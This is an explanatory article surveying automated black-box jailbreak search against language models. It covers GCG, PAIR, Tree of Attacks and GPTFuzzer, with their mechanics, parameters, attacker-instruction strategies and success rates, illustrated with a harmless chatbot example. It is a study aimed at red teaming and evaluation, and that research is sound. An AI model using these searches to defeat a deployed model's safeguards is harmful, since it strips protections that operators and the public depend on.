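# Automated black-box attacks on language models: attacker models, tree search and fuzzing, and the skills they require

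## What automated black-box attack search is, and who the two kinds of attacker are

Automated black-box attack search uses software to find inputs that make a language model break its rules. The software can only send the model text and read its replies. Companies run these searches on their own chatbots, researchers run them to compare models and defences, and malicious people can run them too. Most of the methods date from 2022 or later. Attacking machine-learning models used to be a specialty of the people who build them, while attacking computer systems was a separate profession. Automated search may make that division matter less.

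Suppose a grocer puts a chatbot on its website and instructs it never to write the word "pineapple". Someone writes a program to make the chatbot write it. The program first sends a direct request for the word, which the chatbot refuses. The program then requests a list of tropical fruit, and after that the missing item on a pizza menu. It processes each reply before generating the next request, and it stops when "pineapple" appears.

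The chatbot is the *target model*, meaning the language model, or system built on one, that is under attack. If a second language model writes the requests, it is the *attacker model*. The *judge* is whatever decides whether an attempt has worked, which may be a person, a rule or another model. Here the judge can be a single line of code that looks for nine letters, but real goals can rarely be checked so simply. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of about thirty stock phrases, such as "I cannot" and "My apologies", so a page of nonsense would also count as a success.

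The *query budget* is the number of times the program may call the target model. The *attack success rate* is the share of goals, or of attempts, that the judge counts as successful, and the two shares can differ widely. Suppose the program has ten forbidden words to extract and makes 20 calls for each. Twelve of the 200 replies contain the forbidden word, covering eight of the ten words. The success rate is then 80% by goal but 6% by attempt. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) counts by goal, whereas *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines the rate as a share of all the inputs sent.

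A *jailbreak* is an input by which a user gets a model to give help that it should refuse. *Prompt injection* is text, either in a user's message or in other material the model reads, that makes the model disobey higher-priority instructions. The grocer's customer who persuades the chatbot to break the ban has arguably done both, since the ban came from the grocer's instructions. When the attacker and the user are different people, only the second term applies. For example, a stranger might hide a line in a recipe page that makes the chatbot mention pineapples when a customer asks it to summarise the page. Jailbreaks mostly concern content that is dangerous to the public, while injections usually harm a particular user, for example by making an AI agent delete the user's files or send their private data to someone else.

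If the grocer agrees to the exercise in order to find weak spots, it is *red teaming*. If the grocer adds a filter that blocks every message about fruit, and the attacker changes the program to get round the filter, this is an *adaptive attack*, one adjusted to a particular defence.

### Three levels of access

The difficulty of the search depends on what the attacker can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, distinguishes three settings.

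An attacker with *white-box access* has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can compute gradients through them. A gradient estimates how a small change to each part of the input would raise or lower the chance of a chosen output. An attacker with intermediate access cannot see inside the model but receives output probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. An attacker with *black-box access*, in the strict sense, receives only the finished text.

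In the grocer's case, an attacker with the weights can calculate which words of the request to alter. An attacker with the probabilities can see that a rewording that raises "pineapple" from one chance in a million to one in a thousand is worth building on, even though it failed. An attacker who sees only the text may get the same polite refusal to both wordings and be unable to tell which came closer. Nasr and colleagues ran into this problem. With only a yes or no from the judge, their search would have been close to random guessing, so they used a critic model to comment on each attempt and give it a numerical score.

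### GCG, the white-box yardstick

The method against which researchers measured the early black-box searches was itself white-box. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, in July 2023. It leaves the user's request alone and adds a suffix of 20 tokens, usually gibberish to a human eye. The search adjusts the suffix until the model is likely to open its reply by agreeing, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on. If $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input and $x^{\star}$ is the desired opening, $H$ tokens long, the search minimises the loss

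$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}),$$

so that a lower loss means a more probable opening.

Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can only swap one for another, not adjust it slightly like the brightness of a pixel. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of, say, 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 possible single swaps, far too many to test at every step. GCG therefore uses the gradient to shortlist the 256 tokens that look most promising for each position. It picks 512 swaps at random from the shortlist, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, and makes the best swap. The published experiments repeated this for 500 steps, which comes to 256,000 runs of the model for one goal.

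When GCG attacked 100 goals one at a time, it succeeded on 99 with Vicuna-7B, a small open model of the time, and on 56 with Llama-2-7B-Chat. A single suffix fitted to 25 goals at once did better on Llama-2, succeeding on 84 of 100 goals that were not used to fit it.

GCG needs a model's weights to find a suffix, but the suffix is text that anyone can paste into any chatbot. Zou and colleagues tested suffixes found on open models against closed ones. Counting a goal as reached if at least one of several suffixes worked, they succeeded on 86.6% of 388 goals against GPT-3.5, 46.9% against GPT-4 and 2.1% against Claude 2. These figures are dated, since all three models have long had successors. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues still considered gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommended methods that work directly on the text.

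PAIR, a black-box method that Chao and colleagues published in October 2023, made at most 90 calls to the target model per goal, which they compared with 256,000 for GCG. The comparison somewhat overstates PAIR's advantage, because GCG runs on the attacker's own copy of the model, where no company can count the calls, charge for them or block them.

### The loop that the methods share

Apart from its use of gradients, GCG follows the same loop as nearly all attack searches. Nasr and colleagues break this loop into four steps: propose candidates, score them, select the most promising, and update whatever produces the next batch.

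In the grocer's case, the attacker model might propose eight rewordings. The judge scores an outright refusal 1 out of 10 and a reply that describes a spiky yellow fruit without naming it 6. The program shows the attacker model the two best attempts with their replies and prompts it for eight more. This repeats until the word appears or the query budget runs out.

The families of methods differ mainly in how they propose candidate attacks and how they update after each attempt. GCG uses gradients to calculate its candidates. In evolutionary and tree searches, an attacker model usually writes the candidates, and the search updates by changing which past attempts that model sees. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model's weights so that it gets better at writing the kinds of attack that scored well. Human attackers also propose and update. In a competition that Nasr and colleagues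 organised, entrants typed a candidate into a box, watched the target model's reasoning and actions as it responded, and revised the candidate.

### From hand-written jailbreaks to search

People did all of this by hand at first. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after hostile users got it to send racist tweets to more than 50,000 followers. By 2022 manual testing had become organised work. That year Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* and released 38,961 attacks that human testers had made on models of various sizes. But people are slow and expensive, and they tend to find the failures they think to look for.

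*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to test another. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. A second copy of Gopher wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a smaller model flagged offensive answers. The method needed no access to the target's weights. In the simplest version, the question-writer just continued a list of questions to ask someone. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7% of the total.

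Three other versions used those failures. One showed the question-writer examples of questions that had worked, one fine-tuned it on them, and one trained it by reinforcement learning with the judge's verdict as the reward. At the most aggressive setting of reinforcement learning, more than 40% of attempts succeeded, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the model had converged on one kind of question that worked. With a stronger penalty for departing from the original model, the trained model's questions were about as varied, and about as hard for the chatbot, as those written by paid human adversaries for an earlier dataset.

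Perez and colleagues report that finding a prompt to test for a new kind of failure typically took a few minutes, and that one sentence was enough. Anybody could write such a prompt, but the reinforcement-learning version required training a 280-billion-parameter model without letting it collapse into repetition, which very few people could do in 2022.

Their aim was to find any questions that drew a bad answer, so the simplest version never returned to a question that hadn't. The methods of late 2023 worked on one stated goal at a time and used each failed attempt to improve the next. PAIR did this in a running conversation. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) added a step that discards weak candidates before sending them to the target. Other researchers borrowed from software fuzzing, in which security testers feed a program large numbers of altered inputs to see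 which ones break it.

### Two kinds of training

An ML-trained practitioner has learned to build and optimise models. They can write a loss function, know what gradients are useful for, can tell a real improvement from noise, and can train an attacker model given the hardware. A security-trained practitioner has learned to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. They can map what is exposed, work out who might attack it and why, and chain small faults into a serious one. They have also learned how to conduct this work, including agreeing limits with the owner beforehand and reporting what they find.

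NVIDIA describes a similar division of labour in its own AI red team. Existing offensive security teams can handle reconnaissance and technical vulnerabilities, and ML researchers can handle vulnerabilities in the model itself. NVIDIA prefers to put both groups on the same team or on neighbouring ones.

Elsewhere the two groups have had little to do with each other. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. None of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none of them reported scanning a system for weak points or exploiting the ordinary software around the model. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what teams do at work, but such a clean split is unlikely to be due to chance. Sinha and colleagues want the two practices to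 merge because a real attacker goes for the weakest part of a system, whichever discipline it belongs to. After that year's DEF CON hacker convention, CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, instead stressed that testing a model through prompts and attacking the systems around it need different expertise, and that neither can replace the other.

Many security staff and ML practitioners have known little about attacks on ML models. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, and only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of these attacks. Many of the security analysts assumed that popular ML toolkits were already secure against them. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, found that ML practitioners in industry lacked both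 teaching on the subject and an institutional reason to learn it.

The two types of attacker don't cover everyone, and some practitioners fit both. *Summon a demon and bind it*, an interview study that NVIDIA summarises, found hobbyists and artists among the people who attack language models. Of the 22 people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), fourteen described expertise in language models or language processing, seven in safety or security, and four in machine learning or reinforcement learning. These counts total 25, so some people described more than one kind of expertise. NIST, the US standards agency, added AI security to its framework of cybersecurity skills in March 2024 and has since specified what learners should know.

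For a time, the strongest attacks seemed to come from people trained in machine learning. According to Nasr and colleagues, the best attacks in most of computer security come from human ingenuity, supported by tools. With image classifiers, however, gradient methods that needed little compute found small changes to a picture that defeated one defence after another, far more reliably than any person could. Researchers who moved on to language models expected the same.

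GCG seemed to support their view, since their kind of knowledge made it more effective. AutoPrompt, an older method, differs from GCG mainly in choosing one position in the suffix before it looks for a swap, whereas GCG considers swaps at every position. With the same number of model runs per step, considering every position raised success at making Vicuna-7B produce an exact forbidden string from 25% of goals to 88%. Someone without a background in optimisation would be unlikely to think of this change, and could not have used it without the model's weights.

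The advantage was less exclusive than it looked. Zou and colleagues put their code online, so running GCG took much less knowledge than inventing it. They also report a small exercise in which one of them took the requests that had failed against GPT-3.5, spent no more than 30 seconds rewording each, and got nearly all of them through. Rewording therefore worked where the gradient-based attack had failed, and an attacker model can reword requests with text access alone.

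People disagree about how the divide has changed since then, and there are five main views. The first is that anyone can now run these attacks, because methods such as PAIR and Tree of Attacks use an attacker model to write the prompts and need only text access. The second is that attack search is a security technique, descended from fuzzing and evolutionary search, that security-trained people already understand. The third is that the advantage is moving back to machine-learning specialists, who can train attacker models that beat any off-the-shelf model. The fourth is that the strength of the attacker model matters more than the operator's training, so whoever has the best model has the best attack. The fifth is that human security expertise is still needed, because people still find attacks that automated searches miss.

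## The view that anyone can run these attacks: PAIR and Tree of Attacks

Mehrotra and colleagues argue that automated attacks reveal more serious flaws than manual ones, partly because they are usable "by anyone without an understanding of LLMs". If that is right, an attacker needs no training in machine learning or security, so it hardly matters which is the better preparation.

The claim has considerable merit. Someone who runs PAIR or Tree of Attacks types in a goal and waits. They need no special hardware, because they can use every model involved through an API, the paid interface through which programs call a model. When Chao and colleagues ran PAIR against Vicuna, a successful attack took 34 seconds on average, used 366 MB of ordinary memory and cost about three cents. GCG took 1.8 hours per goal and used 72 GB of memory on a data-centre graphics card. Tree of Attacks cost less than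 three dollars per goal, even against the strongest commercial models of early 2024.

Before these tools existed, an untrained person's best option was to copy a jailbreak posted online. Chao and colleagues tried ten of the most popular ones on GPT-4. These worked for 3% of goals on average, compared with 48% for PAIR.

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) make the same claim more strongly in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*. They gave four reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) a single set of instructions and let them talk to nine target models without further supervision. They conclude that jailbreaking has become inexpensive and open to non-experts, and report an overall success rate of 97.14% on 70 harmful requests. That rate is 68 out of 70, so it probably counts a request as fulfilled if any of the 36 pairings of attacker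 and target succeeded. A novice with one attacker model and one target should expect a lower success rate.

### How PAIR works

PAIR stands for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. Its inspiration is social engineering, the con artist's craft of talking people into things.

Before the first round, the program gives the attacker model a long set of instructions. These state the goal, describe the job as red teaming, say that the target has safeguards, and set the answer format. They also recommend a persuasive strategy, with examples and an explanation of why each should work. Chao and colleagues wrote three versions, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority.

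In each round the attacker model writes one candidate, the program sends it to the target model, and the judge decides whether the reply fulfils the goal. If it does, the program returns the candidate and stops. If not, the program adds the candidate, the reply and the score to the attacker model's chat history and starts the next round.

The attacker model has the whole history of attempts, while the target model receives only the newest candidate prompt. Twenty failed attempts therefore do not make the target more likely to refuse the next one.

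With every new candidate, the attacker model also writes a short self-assessment of why the last attempt got its score and what to change. Making a model reason in writing before it answers tends to improve the answer, but the gain here was small. Without the self-assessment, the attack succeeded against Vicuna on 87% of goals, down from 93%.

Each run of this loop is called a stream. PAIR runs $N$ streams in parallel, each for up to $K$ rounds, so it makes at most $N \times K$ calls to the target model. Chao and colleagues chose 30 streams of three rounds, which gives the limit of 90 calls per goal.

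PAIR as published runs each conversation for only three rounds, so it is mostly a wide search for a good opening, with a little revision afterwards. In a test that allowed up to twelve rounds per conversation, successes were most likely on the first or second attempt, and further rounds added less and less. Beyond 50 rounds, the results got worse because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself.

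Suppose PAIR attacks the grocer's chatbot, which must never write "pineapple". It runs three streams of three rounds each, so it has nine calls, and a judge model scores each reply from 1 to 10, giving 10 only to replies that contain the word.

In round one, the three streams start from nearly the same instructions and make one call each. Two make nearly the same request, for a story set at a fruit market. The chatbot writes both stories but leaves the fruit out, so each scores 1. The third stream asks for a piña colada recipe, and the reply calls for "a spiky tropical fruit" and scores 6.

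In round two, the first stream's self-assessment is that a story leaves the chatbot free to pick other fruit, so the attacker model switches to a crossword clue with nine blanks. The chatbot declines, which scores 1. The second stream adds detail to its story but drifts off topic and requests a tale about a banana seller. The chatbot supplies one, which also scores 1. The third stream keeps the drink and requests a shopping list for it. The list includes "tropical juice" and scores 5. The total so far is six calls.

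In round three, the first stream tries another crossword clue and the second another banana story, and both fail. The third goes back to the drink and asks for a word-for-word translation of its Spanish name. The chatbot's translation includes "pineapple", and the search ends after nine calls.

### What PAIR achieved in 2023 and 2024

The main experiment used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The attacker was Mixtral, then a leading open model, and the judge was Llama Guard, a model Meta built to classify text as safe or unsafe. PAIR succeeded on 88% of the requests against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. Successful searches against GPT-4 took 24 calls on average.

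PAIR did far worse against some other models, succeeding 4% of the time against Llama-2, 3% against Claude Instant 1.2 and 0% against Claude 2.1. Chao and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training. In the same test, GCG succeeded only 2% of the time against Llama-2, even though it had access to the model's weights.

On a different set of 50 requests, with Vicuna as the attacker, PAIR's success rate was 62% against GPT-4 and 6% against Claude 2.1. The targets ranked similarly, but the percentages depended on the requests, the attacker model and the judge. Because these targets are old, the figures are useful mainly for comparing methods.

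### How Tree of Attacks works

Mehrotra and colleagues saw two weaknesses in PAIR. First, its parallel streams wasted calls on near-duplicates, since each began from the same history and many of their first attempts followed almost the same strategy. Second, most candidates were off-topic, meaning they no longer requested what the goal required, like the tale about the banana seller. An attacker model that had just written an off-topic candidate was considerably more likely to write another, so leaving the failures in the history as a warning did not help.

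Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning or TAP, grows a tree of attempts. Each node holds one candidate and the history that led to it. An evaluator, which is a language model, does two jobs: it checks whether candidates are on topic, and it acts as the judge. Every round has four steps:

1. Branch. For each attempt at the tips of the tree, the attacker model writes several revisions.
2. Prune for topic. The evaluator compares each revision with the goal, and the program deletes those that have drifted. The target model never sees them.
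3. Attack and score. The program sends the remaining revisions to the target model, and the evaluator scores the replies from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the search.
4. Prune for score. If too many attempts are left, the program keeps only the highest-scoring ones for the next round.

The operator sets three numbers. The branching factor $b$ is the number of revisions per attempt, the width $w$ is the number of attempts that survive a round, and the depth $d$ is the maximum number of rounds. Round $r$ therefore has at most

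$$b \cdot \min(b^{\,r-1},\, w)$$

candidates. The published experiments used a branching factor of 4, a width of 10 and a depth of 10. That allows 4 candidates in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the other eight, or 340 in all. In practice most searches ended much sooner, and the average against most targets was below 30 calls.

With a branching factor of 1 and no pruning, TAP's tree is a single chain of revisions, which is one stream of PAIR. Mehrotra and colleagues describe TAP as PAIR with a few additional lines of code.

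Suppose the attack on the grocer's chatbot uses a branching factor of 2 and a width of 4. In round one, the attacker model writes two candidates, the market story and the piña colada recipe. Both are on topic, so the program sends both, which takes two calls, and they score 1 and 6 as before.

In round two, each attempt gets two revisions. The story becomes the crossword clue and the tale about the banana seller, and the evaluator discards the tale before it reaches the chatbot. The recipe becomes the shopping list and a question about where the drink's name comes from. The chatbot declines the crossword clue, which scores 1, and the shopping list scores 5. The question about the name scores 7 because the chatbot replies that the second Spanish word means "strained" but doesn't explain the first. That makes five calls, and since only three attempts are left, all of them are kept.

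Round three has six revisions. The evaluator drops one that has gone off topic, to orange juice, and the program starts sending the other five. The third, which asks for the word-for-word translation, succeeds, and the search ends after eight calls. If all five had failed, the program would have kept the best four, the maximum for this tree, and written two revisions of each, so no later round could have more than eight candidates.

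PAIR used one of its nine calls to the target on a duplicate story and two on bananas, while TAP used none of its eight on either. The difference in totals means nothing in an invented example. TAP also needed 12 candidates from the attacker model, 12 topic checks and 8 scores, which makes 32 model calls that the grocer never sees, compared with 18 for PAIR. Pruning reduces the number of calls to the target, but it doesn't reduce the total work of the search by the same amount.

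### What the tree adds

Mehrotra and colleagues ran both methods on 50 harmful requests, with Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator. The table gives the share of goals reached and the average number of calls to the target per goal, including failed searches.

| Target model | TAP: goals reached | TAP: calls | PAIR: goals reached | PAIR: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
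| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

(For PAIR on GPT-4, the paper's introduction gives 37.7 calls instead of 39.6.) GPT-4 also judged these results. When the researchers read the replies without knowing which method had produced them, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 fell to 74% and PAIR's stayed at 60%, so TAP's lead shrank by about half.

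A filter also hindered TAP less than PAIR. When Llama Guard screened GPT-4 Turbo's replies, TAP still succeeded on 80% of goals, while PAIR's success rate fell from 44% to 22%.

To find out which part of the method made it work, Mehrotra and colleagues removed one part at a time and attacked GPT-4 Turbo again. Without branching, success fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the search up to 40 times per goal and counted any success. Without the topic check, success fell to 72%, because off-topic attempts took up places among the ten attempts the search kept and sometimes pushed out every on-topic one. The average number of calls also rose from 22.5 to 55.4, which is about two and a half times as many, though the paper reports it as nearly twice.

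Branching accounts for most of the attack's success, and pruning accounts for most of its efficiency. To use both, the operator only has to set three numbers, and the paper provides values for them.

### What the tool already contains

An operator can run the attack without expertise only because the people who built the tool put theirs into it. The experiments give some idea of how much each part of that expertise matters.

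The success of these attacks depends partly on the attacker model's instructions. When Chao and colleagues left out the worked examples, PAIR's success against Vicuna fell from 93% of goals to 76%, and the attacks became more direct and less inventive. TAP was less sensitive to changes in its instructions. With a simpler set and no detailed examples, it still reached 82% success against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 84% for the full version, though it needed 35 calls instead of 22.5. A better search can apparently replace some of the skill in writing instructions. But even the simpler set included general advice on strategy, so this did not test what a beginner would write from scratch.

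The choice of judge matters much more. When GPT-3.5 Turbo replaced GPT-4 as the evaluator, TAP's success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%. The weaker evaluator repeatedly mistook failed attacks for successes, which ended the search after about four calls on average. A simple check for refusal phrases did equally badly. These percentages are based on GPT-4's judgments of the final replies. An operator who used the cheaper model to save money and trusted its judgments would have believed that nearly every attack had worked.

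Chao and colleagues set PAIR to run many short streams because the long ones they tested got stuck. They also found that open models make more convenient attackers, since the program can begin each answer for them in the required format and cut it off at the right place. This was impossible with GPT-3.5, which tended to make up an assessment of a previous attempt when there had been none. Someone who downloads the code can use these solutions without knowing about the problems.

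Even the choice between the two methods is less obvious than the table suggests. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests related to crimes under US law, includes tests of both on two small open models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. PAIR drew highly harmful replies in every category of crime, while TAP did much worse and had almost no effect on Gemma-2B. An operator who had read only the 2023 paper would have chosen TAP, the less effective method in these tests.

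### What the user must still supply

The most awkward requirement is an attacker model that will write jailbreaks, because a safety-trained model may refuse. Mehrotra and colleagues list willingness among their requirements for an attacker. When Chao and colleagues compared three attackers against Vicuna, GPT-3.5 did worst, succeeding on 69% of goals. Mixtral succeeded on 88%, and Vicuna as attacker on 78%, despite being by far the smallest of the three. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did worse partly because of its safety training and partly because it had trouble with the format.

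Three years later the obstacle is larger. Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026), in *ATTCK-R*, needed an attacker model for a new multi-turn method. Most of the instruction-tuned models they tried refused, even when they presented the task as red teaming. Llama-3.3-70B produced usable attacks for only 16% to 21% of 100 goals, depending on the target, and those attacks were mostly weak. Only models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family complied consistently. Rahman and colleagues complain that reproducible red teaming now depends on whether a compliant model happens to be available.

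An attacker model that complies is available, though, and anyone can download it. The four reasoning models that Hagendorff and colleagues used also followed their instructions, and these included Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 3 Mini and a Qwen model. Other researchers avoid the problem by using open models that no longer refuse anything. Refusals by attacker models will stop a novice who tries the first chatbot that comes to mind, but probably not one who spends an afternoon reading about which models comply.

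The user must also keep the software running. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) describes a large campaign at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence against Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. One PAIR run stopped about halfway because a bug sent requests to the wrong place. Another ran out of credit, and the institute then abandoned it as too expensive. These runs covered thousands of goals, and a person with a single goal would face smaller versions of the same problems. They are ordinary software problems, but someone who has never worked with an API would find them harder than anything to do with language models.

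Finally, the user has to know whether the attack worked. In Franco's campaign, a fast scorer guided each search, and a panel of five strong models later reviewed every attempt the scorer had flagged as a success. An attack counted only if at least four of the five agreed. When PAIR attacked Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 333 successes, or 15.5% of those the scorer had flagged, so the scorer must have flagged about 2,150 of the 4,346 attempts. Without the panel, an operator would have reported a success rate near 49% instead of 7.7%.

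An attacker can also mistake a success for a refusal. About a fifth of the confirmed successes that Franco sampled from one set of attacks on Fable 5.1 opened like a refusal and then supplied the harmful content, so anyone who read only the first lines would have missed them. Someone who wants one particular answer can read the whole reply. The better they know the subject, the better they can tell a correct answer from a plausible one, but knowledge of language models helps little with that.

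### Against the models of 2025 and 2026

PAIR and TAP are now standard baselines for newer attacks, so there are figures for recent targets. The table below draws on three sources. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) included PAIR in a set of 46 tests, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) used TAP in a comparison of attacks and defences. In the third, Franco's campaign, each method attacked a goal once, so the rates by goal and by attempt are the same.

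| Target model | PAIR | TAP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | – | Deniz and colleagues |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 62% | – | Deniz and colleagues |
| GPT-5 mini | 25% | – | Deniz and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% | – | Deniz and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1% | – | Deniz and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 17% | *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.7% (partial run) | 8.5% | Franco |
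| Fable 5 | 4.7% (partial run) | 5.0% | Franco |
| Fable 5.1 | – | 8.8% | Franco |

The five models Deniz and colleagues tested are not their makers' strongest. The paper's tables label some of them simply "GPT-5" or "Gemini 3", but its appendix shows that these were the small, cheap versions.

A method from 2023 still defeated Gemini 3 Flash on four out of five goals but almost always failed against Qwen3.5-27B. Whether anyone can run these attacks successfully therefore seems to depend at least as much on the target as on the attacker. A novice has a good chance of getting harmful text if any chatbot will do, but not if they have to break a particular well-defended model, at least on any single goal.

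Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare. Mehrotra and colleagues reported 94% for TAP against GPT-4o, while *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports 36%. For Llama-2, the rates are 4% and 34%, respectively. The same algorithm gives very different results with different goals, judges and settings, which is one more reason to doubt that a user who doesn't understand these factors will get the published numbers.

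Franco's version of TAP was also much smaller than the original. With a depth of 3, a width of 4 and a branching factor of 3, it could make at most 24 calls per goal instead of 340. A larger tree might have found more successful attacks, though probably not many times more, since most successes came within the first one or two steps. The results also don't isolate the effect of the target model, because the attack on Fable 5.1 used a newer attacker model than the attacks on the other two. Fable 5 often returned no reply. When it did reply, TAP succeeded on 9.7% of attempts, close to the 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

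In the same campaign, fixed tricks, such as encoding a request or wrapping it in a well-known role-play template, succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Copying a jailbreak from the internet, as novices used to do, has nearly stopped working on these models, but automated search still works. Search added little against Fable 5.1, where an attacker model that rewrote each request once to be more persuasive, without seeing any reply, succeeded on 7.6% of goals, about one percentage point less than TAP. The same method succeeded on 0.4% of goals against Fable 5.

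Franco stresses that the campaign produced its harmful replies automatically and cheaply, with "no human expert in the loop". No expert took part in the loop itself, but people who knew the field had selected attacker models that would not refuse, set the size of the tree, and assembled a panel to throw out false successes. A packaged tool can include most of those decisions, so Mehrotra and colleagues' claim holds up reasonably well for someone who uses such a tool unmodified against a target it can already beat.

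The view that anyone can run these attacks holds up less well when the tool fails. After PAIR did poorly on Llama-2 and Claude, Chao and colleagues wrote that such models may require "greater manual involvement", meaning rewriting the attacker model's instructions or adjusting the search settings. To do either sensibly, the operator has to work out why the attempts are failing, and the software offers little help with that beyond the attacker model's own guesses.

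## The view that attack search is a security technique: fuzzing and evolutionary search

Security testers automated the search for attacks decades before chatbots existed. Their main technique is fuzzing, which means testing a program with many altered inputs. On this view, PAIR and Tree of Attacks are fuzzers that generate English prompts. When such a tool stops finding attacks, the operator has to work out why, and security-trained practitioners have years of practice doing that with ordinary fuzzers.

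Fuzzing has a strong record of finding software flaws. In *VeriGrey*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) credit OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source software, with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. They want to test AI agents similarly, partly because the existing community of people who build and use fuzzing tools could contribute.

### How software fuzzing works

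In 1990 Barton Miller and colleagues fed random characters to the standard utility programs of several versions of Unix. On each version, between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or hung. The test required no knowledge of the programs' code, but random input can leave much of a program untested. A program that takes a date as input rejects nearly every random string at its first check, so the code after that check rarely runs.

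AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a free tool released in 2013, gets further by recording which branches of the code each input runs. A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision, such as whether a date includes a month. AFL might test a program that reads dates as follows:

1. Seed. The tester supplies a valid input, such as 05/12/2026.
2. Mutation. AFL makes a small change to the seed. Deleting two characters gives 05//2026.
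3. Execution. AFL runs the program on the new input. If the program crashes, AFL saves the input as evidence of a bug.
4. Selection. If the input ran a branch that no earlier input had reached, AFL adds it to the pool of seeds, even though nothing crashed.

The input 05//2026 only produces an error message, but it is the first to run the code for a missing month. AFL therefore saves it and keeps changing it, and a descendant such as //2026 may crash that code. Because reaching new code counts as progress, AFL can advance for hours without a crash.

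Miller's method was black-box. Testers call AFL grey-box, since it records the program's branches but does not analyse its source code.

### GPTFuzzer

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) modelled their tool, GPTFUZZER, on the fuzzer AFL. It needs only black-box access and searches for jailbreak templates, which are texts with a blank for a harmful question. One good template can work for many questions, so it is more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak written for one question.

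Suppose the grocer's chatbot must never write any of ten fruit names. A template might be a request for a shelf label for a crate of "____". GPTFuzzer would fill the blank with each name in turn, send the ten requests and count how many replies contain the fruit named in the request.

Yu and colleagues seeded GPTFuzzer with 77 templates that people had written and shared, using only those that fit any question and need a single message.

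AFL mutates bits and characters, which would turn most sentences into nonsense. GPTFuzzer instead has a language model rewrite the template in one of five ways. The examples all start from "Write the shelf label for a crate of ___."

| Mutation | What the model does | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Writes new content in the same style | "Write the delivery note for a box of ___." |
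| Crossover | Merges two templates | "Write the shelf label for a jam made from ___." |
| Expand | Adds text at the beginning | "The shop opens in an hour. Write the shelf label for a crate of ___." |
| Shorten | Condenses the template | "Label for a crate of ___." |
| Rephrase | Keeps the meaning and changes the wording | "Draft the sign that goes above a crate of ___." |

The program checks whether each reply counts as a success using a small classifier, which Yu and colleagues trained on replies they had labelled by hand. It adds the new template to the pool of seeds if the template works for at least one question, and otherwise discards it.

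### Choosing the next seed

A fuzzer with hundreds of seeds has to decide which to mutate next. If it always picks the seed with the best record, it may never discover that another is better. If it picks at random, it wastes most of its calls. One common compromise gives every seed a score and picks the highest:

$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the seed's average reward, $N$ is the number of rounds so far, $n$ is the number of times the search has picked this seed, and $c$ is a constant that the operator sets. In the grocer's case, the reward could be the share of the ten names that the chatbot wrote. The second term is a bonus for seeds that the search has rarely picked.

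Suppose the search has run for 100 rounds with $c = 0.5$. The shelf label has had 40 turns and an average reward of 0.5. The delivery note has had 4 turns and an average reward of 0.2. Their scores are

$$0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 100}{41}} \approx 0.74 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2 + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 100}{5}} \approx 0.88,$$

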